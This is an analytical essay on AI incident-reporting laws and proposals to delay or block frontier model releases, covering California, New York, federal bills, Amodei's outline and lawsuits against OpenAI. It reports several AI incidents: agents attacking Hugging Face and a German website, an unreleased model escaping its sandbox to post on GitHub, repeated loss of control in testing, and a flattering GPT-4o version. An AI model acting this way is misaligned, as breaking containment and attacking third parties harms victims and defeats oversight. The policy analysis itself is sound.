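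Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries might reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is hurt, but they would be least informative about a danger the developer had misjudged, because they are based on the developer's own assessments.

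Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell how often companies report. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but gave no number. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If that report shows no incidents, readers will face the same difficulty the FDA had in the 1980s with device makers that filed no reports.

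The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### How candid the companies were

Anthropic provides the best evidence for voluntary candour. It searched for intrusions it had previously missed and published its findings, although American law did not require it to publish them. A badly designed reporting duty could discourage such searches. SB 53's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't examine its logs has nothing to report. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that a duty to disclose makes a company less willing to look, unless the law also requires it to look.

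Still, Anthropic disclosed when it was least embarrassing to do so, just after OpenAI had admitted to something worse and shortly before Meta made its own admission. Carmakers likewise benefit from announcing a recall after a rival does. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have searched the logs months later or not at all.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. It identified its models as the attackers, gave evidence to legislators and allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate. On 20 July, the day before it accepted responsibility for the attack, it also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing software. But Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the break-in, and the victim and law enforcement might eventually have traced it to OpenAI. It is therefore unclear from this case whether OpenAI would have disclosed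 the attack if nobody had noticed it.

OpenAI was less open about earlier events. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI also limited what the outside investigators could examine. They studied 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and responded.

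These limits excluded the questions that matter most for judging a developer, which are what OpenAI knew before the attack and what it did about it. There may be good reasons for some of the limits. An inquiry restricted to the agents' behaviour could finish quickly, and OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help with the response to the breach. A regulator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's consent to ask the excluded questions, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that could ask them.

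Some critics doubt that disclosure hurt OpenAI much. Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* suggested that the company could present its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This may have softened the embarrassment, but admitting to an attack on another company also drew investigations from several states. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that voluntary reporting draws the most scrutiny to the companies that disclose the most, while others avoid it by saying nothing.

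### Attempts to widen the law

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

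The most useful part of OpenAI's proposal is the duty to monitor, because developers could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. But the proposal defines a serious incident narrowly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the definition as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and, because of the word "could", some near misses. It might not cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, or one that took over a website without reading anything private. It would not cover agents that seized control of OpenAI's own research computers, because no third party would be involved.

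OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a wider reporting duty that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent break-ins. The recommendations came out on 18 November. They propose expanding incident reporting and giving the state much stronger powers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

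Supporters of the existing laws argue that a modest start was right. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the best first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and adds that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, the law failed its first major test, because the state learned about the year's most important AI incidents from the companies' public announcements.

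Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change. The statute requires an annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, of the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's, but the reporting section gives it no power to add new kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency that power, so that the list can change without a new law each time. For now, only the Legislature can change it. If another developer's agents break into a company next month and nobody is hurt, California will apply the same four clauses, and so will New York once its law takes effect.

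## Proposals to give the state power to stop a release

California and New York will learn of some dangerous incidents through their reporting laws, but those laws don't let either state keep a model off the market. Legislators and AI companies have proposed four ways to go further. A law could forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Each developer would then judge its own model and answer to a court if it judged badly. A law could also require outside testing before release, impose a fixed waiting period, or let an official block a model or shut it down. Some proposals combine several of these.

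| Proposal | What would stop or delay a model | Who judges the danger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California bill | Release ban | The developer, then a court | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York's original RAISE bill | Release ban | The developer, then a court | Ban removed from the final law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US Senate | Compulsory federal testing | The developer, after seeing the results | No recorded action since September 2025 |
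| California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 | State standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown | Independent testers and the state | Recommendations, not yet law |
| Dario Amodei's outline of November 2026 | Testing, a blocking power and a waiting period | A government agency | An essay, not a bill |

### Bans that developers apply to themselves

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer could not have offered such a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", according to LegiPlex's digest. Critical harms included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly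 (2025), the developer would also have had to write safety protocols before training and be able to shut the model down. Starting in 2026, it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

A developer would have run its own tests, decided that the remaining risk was reasonable, and released the model without asking permission. The Attorney General could have sued afterwards. American law treats cars in a similar way. A court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, so an honest mistake would not have been a complete defence. But nobody knows in advance what a court will consider unreasonable, and by the time it rules, the harm may be done or the weights may be public.

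Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that he would not settle for a solution that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and their advice led to SB 53, which relies on transparency and does not ban any releases.

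New York went through much the same process a year later. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

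Neither ban would have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face, because both made an exception for testing. SB 1047's other duties might have helped, since they began before training.

### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in the U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Officials would try to break the models' safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker would, then give each developer a formal report on the risks. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

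The bill would not require a model to pass its evaluation before release. A developer whose model did terribly could release the model the day after reading the report. The developer would then have known about the danger, which should make a later lawsuit against it easier to win. The bill is mainly a way to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

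The department might still gain some power over when models are released, because a developer could not release a model until it supplied what the department needed for the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the bill gives the department no formal regulatory authority but amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme".

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, although its sponsors can reintroduce it. A much longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section whose headings match the bill's, so the idea has support from at least one more Republican.

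OpenAI has also proposed outside evaluation without a power to block releases, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. A bipartisan House draft bill of June 2026 is weaker still on this point. Its federal AI centre would evaluate models and write voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but large developers would have to report critical safety incidents.

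### A waiting period

Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying out, and an agency could extend the wait. The law would probably include narrow exceptions for safety and security work.

During the wait, a company could sell a new model to the public from the first day, provided that it met the other rules, but its own researchers could not use the model to build the next one. This would inconvenience Anthropic's engineers, who would have to do their capabilities research with an older version of Claude for two or three months. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since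 it would keep a loop of AI building AI from speeding up before people had studied each new model.

With a fixed waiting period, nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous or persuade an official that it is safe. But for the same reason, the wait ends on schedule even if researchers find something alarming on the last day, unless the agency steps in. The law would also have to define "significantly more capable", because a company could otherwise train a series of slightly better models and never trigger the wait. The proposal needs evaluators with access to the company's internal work, partly because outsiders could not see whether staff were keeping to the rule.

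### Power to block or shut down a model

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei's November outline goes considerably further. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model for dangers such as hacking, loss of control and help with biological weapons. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, its use inside the company, or the training run.

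An agency would also set capability levels and the safeguards a model must have at each. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if nobody had shown that it was about to cause harm. In September Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research instead. He now prefers capability levels because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

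This proposal is closer to premarket approval than any of the bills, and it would also cover models still under test, such as the unreleased one that helped attack Hugging Face. But the agency would have to judge a model before it existed, using forecasts from the developer that wants to train it.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report of 18 November recommends that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

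Unlike a release hold, a shutdown order recalls a model that is already in use, so it helps with dangers that testing missed. It doesn't help once the model's weights are public. Officials might rarely issue such orders, just as the FDA rarely orders recalls of medical devices.

Newsom has signed two laws that prepare for the independent testing. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The shutdown power and the mandatory standards need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

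Federal law could also block California's measures. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The House draft would bar states from regulating how companies develop frontier models but let them regulate models already in use. If it became law, California would probably lose the cap on self-improvement, but the shutdown order might survive. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

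Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass an AI bill, though the White House might not welcome it. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill.

### Who would control the regulator

Since 2025, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The fear is that the cost of complying with the rules it prefers would keep smaller rivals out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the outside evaluators belong to a small movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic's friends would in effect inspect its competitors.

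Other critics accept the need for regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it is foolish of President Trump to say that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

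Amodei replies that the rules would fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. That depends on the threshold. A critic quoted by Hot Air says Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated a draft covering any model trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. Anthropic's published framework (2026) has a narrower scope, combining dangerous capabilities with revenue and spending tests meant to identify very large developers. Legislators could remove much of the worry about scope by adopting the narrower version. METR's critical review in October is some evidence against the claim about friendly evaluators, but a law still should not depend on evaluators the company has chosen.

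Sacks also objects that AI companies that want to slow down do not need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). This is true, and the holds of 2026 are examples. But a company that slows down alone cannot make its rivals do the same, and an agreement among them could break competition law. Sacks's objection is a good answer to companies that use the lack of a law as an excuse for not slowing down, but it does not answer the case for binding companies that would never do so voluntarily.

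Officials could also block releases for political ends. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. He complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who would control it.

Officials have already stopped a model without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation"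 less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

Amodei responds by proposing a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would be better than what happened in June. However, a new law would not by itself remove the government's existing powers, and an administration that disliked a company could use either those or the new ones. Rejecting the proposals would not keep politics out of release decisions either, as the June episode shows. Legislators therefore have a reason to restrict the informal methods when they create a formal one.

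### Expertise, delay and foreign rivals

Hot Air argues that nobody outside the frontier companies knows enough to regulate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's proposal is less dismissive, but notes that most of what such a system needs, including agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, does not yet exist. The blogger thezvi, who supports Amodei's principles, doubts that the tests would have consequences and thinks a determined company could satisfy almost any required risk report without being candid. Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

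Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work on site. The evaluators could come from the government or from organisations it licenses. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal right of entry would help evaluators get that access.

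Staff and money are a separate problem. The House draft would give $100 million a year for three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that Amodei wants to put in charge. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a new expert agency, but the White House's March framework opposes creating one. Of the four designs, a waiting period requires the least technical judgement from officials and a power to block training requires the most, so it would make sense to introduce the four in order of how much judgement they require.

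Sacks objects most strongly to delay. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls an earlier plan for testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He says the FAA and FDA take years to approve products and that China would win. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so even a two-month review of each would disrupt how AI companies work. Patients, businesses and people defending against hacking would also wait longer for useful systems.

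Setting a legal deadline for each review or exempting small updates would limit the damage, though small updates can also cause problems, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did. The objection doesn't apply to the bans in SB 1047 and RAISE, which involved no queue, and it applies only weakly to Amodei's waiting period, which allows sales to continue.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer, because American limits would not bind Chinese laboratories, which published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. Hot Air cites an index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and says that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper. An American regulator could forbid companies to sell such a model in the United States but could not stop people from downloading it.

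Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. He and thezvi think this leaves room for reasonable precautions, especially if the United States tightens controls on chip exports to China. They are probably right about delays of a few weeks or months, as the head start from the Mythos hold suggests. A much longer hold would mainly prevent accidents with the American models, because an equally capable model would by then be free to download.

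Some politicians consider these proposals too timid. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban what Casar calls "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

### Lawsuits instead of a hold

Under liability law, the developer decides whether to release and must pay if the release causes harm. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 test how far existing law can substitute for a regulator.

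California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

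The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. For the first claim, it must prove that OpenAI did something unlawful, unfair or deceptive in its business, but not that any customer lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. For public nuisance, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one company harms that company and not the public, which may be why the complaint also lists intrusions into government databases and websites.

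OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to its efforts to investigate and correct the models' behaviour. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The penalties alone would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count misleading statements to millions of users very differently. A court order matters more because it could require OpenAI to secure its test systems before testing another dangerous model, much like a hold. But Bonta filed the case four months after the attack, and a trial could take years.

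Public Citizen and other nonprofits seek much more in the other lawsuit. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They also rely on California's law against unfair business practices, and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

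The nonprofits have a harder case to prove than Bonta. A private plaintiff under this law must first show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its resources to counter a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits. They must then persuade a judge that building these models is an unfair practice in itself, although no statute forbids it and the worst of the predicted harm has not happened. The executives' warnings are evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but not that each company's precautions are unreasonable. Even a sympathetic judge might hesitate to halt an industry, because the legislature has set no standard for when it could resume.

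Ordinary claims for damages avoid that difficulty because they arise only after an injury. For the same reason, they can't prevent the first disaster, and a developer can't pay damages greater than its assets. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Developers would remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the new rules and an agency had tested the model and allowed its release.
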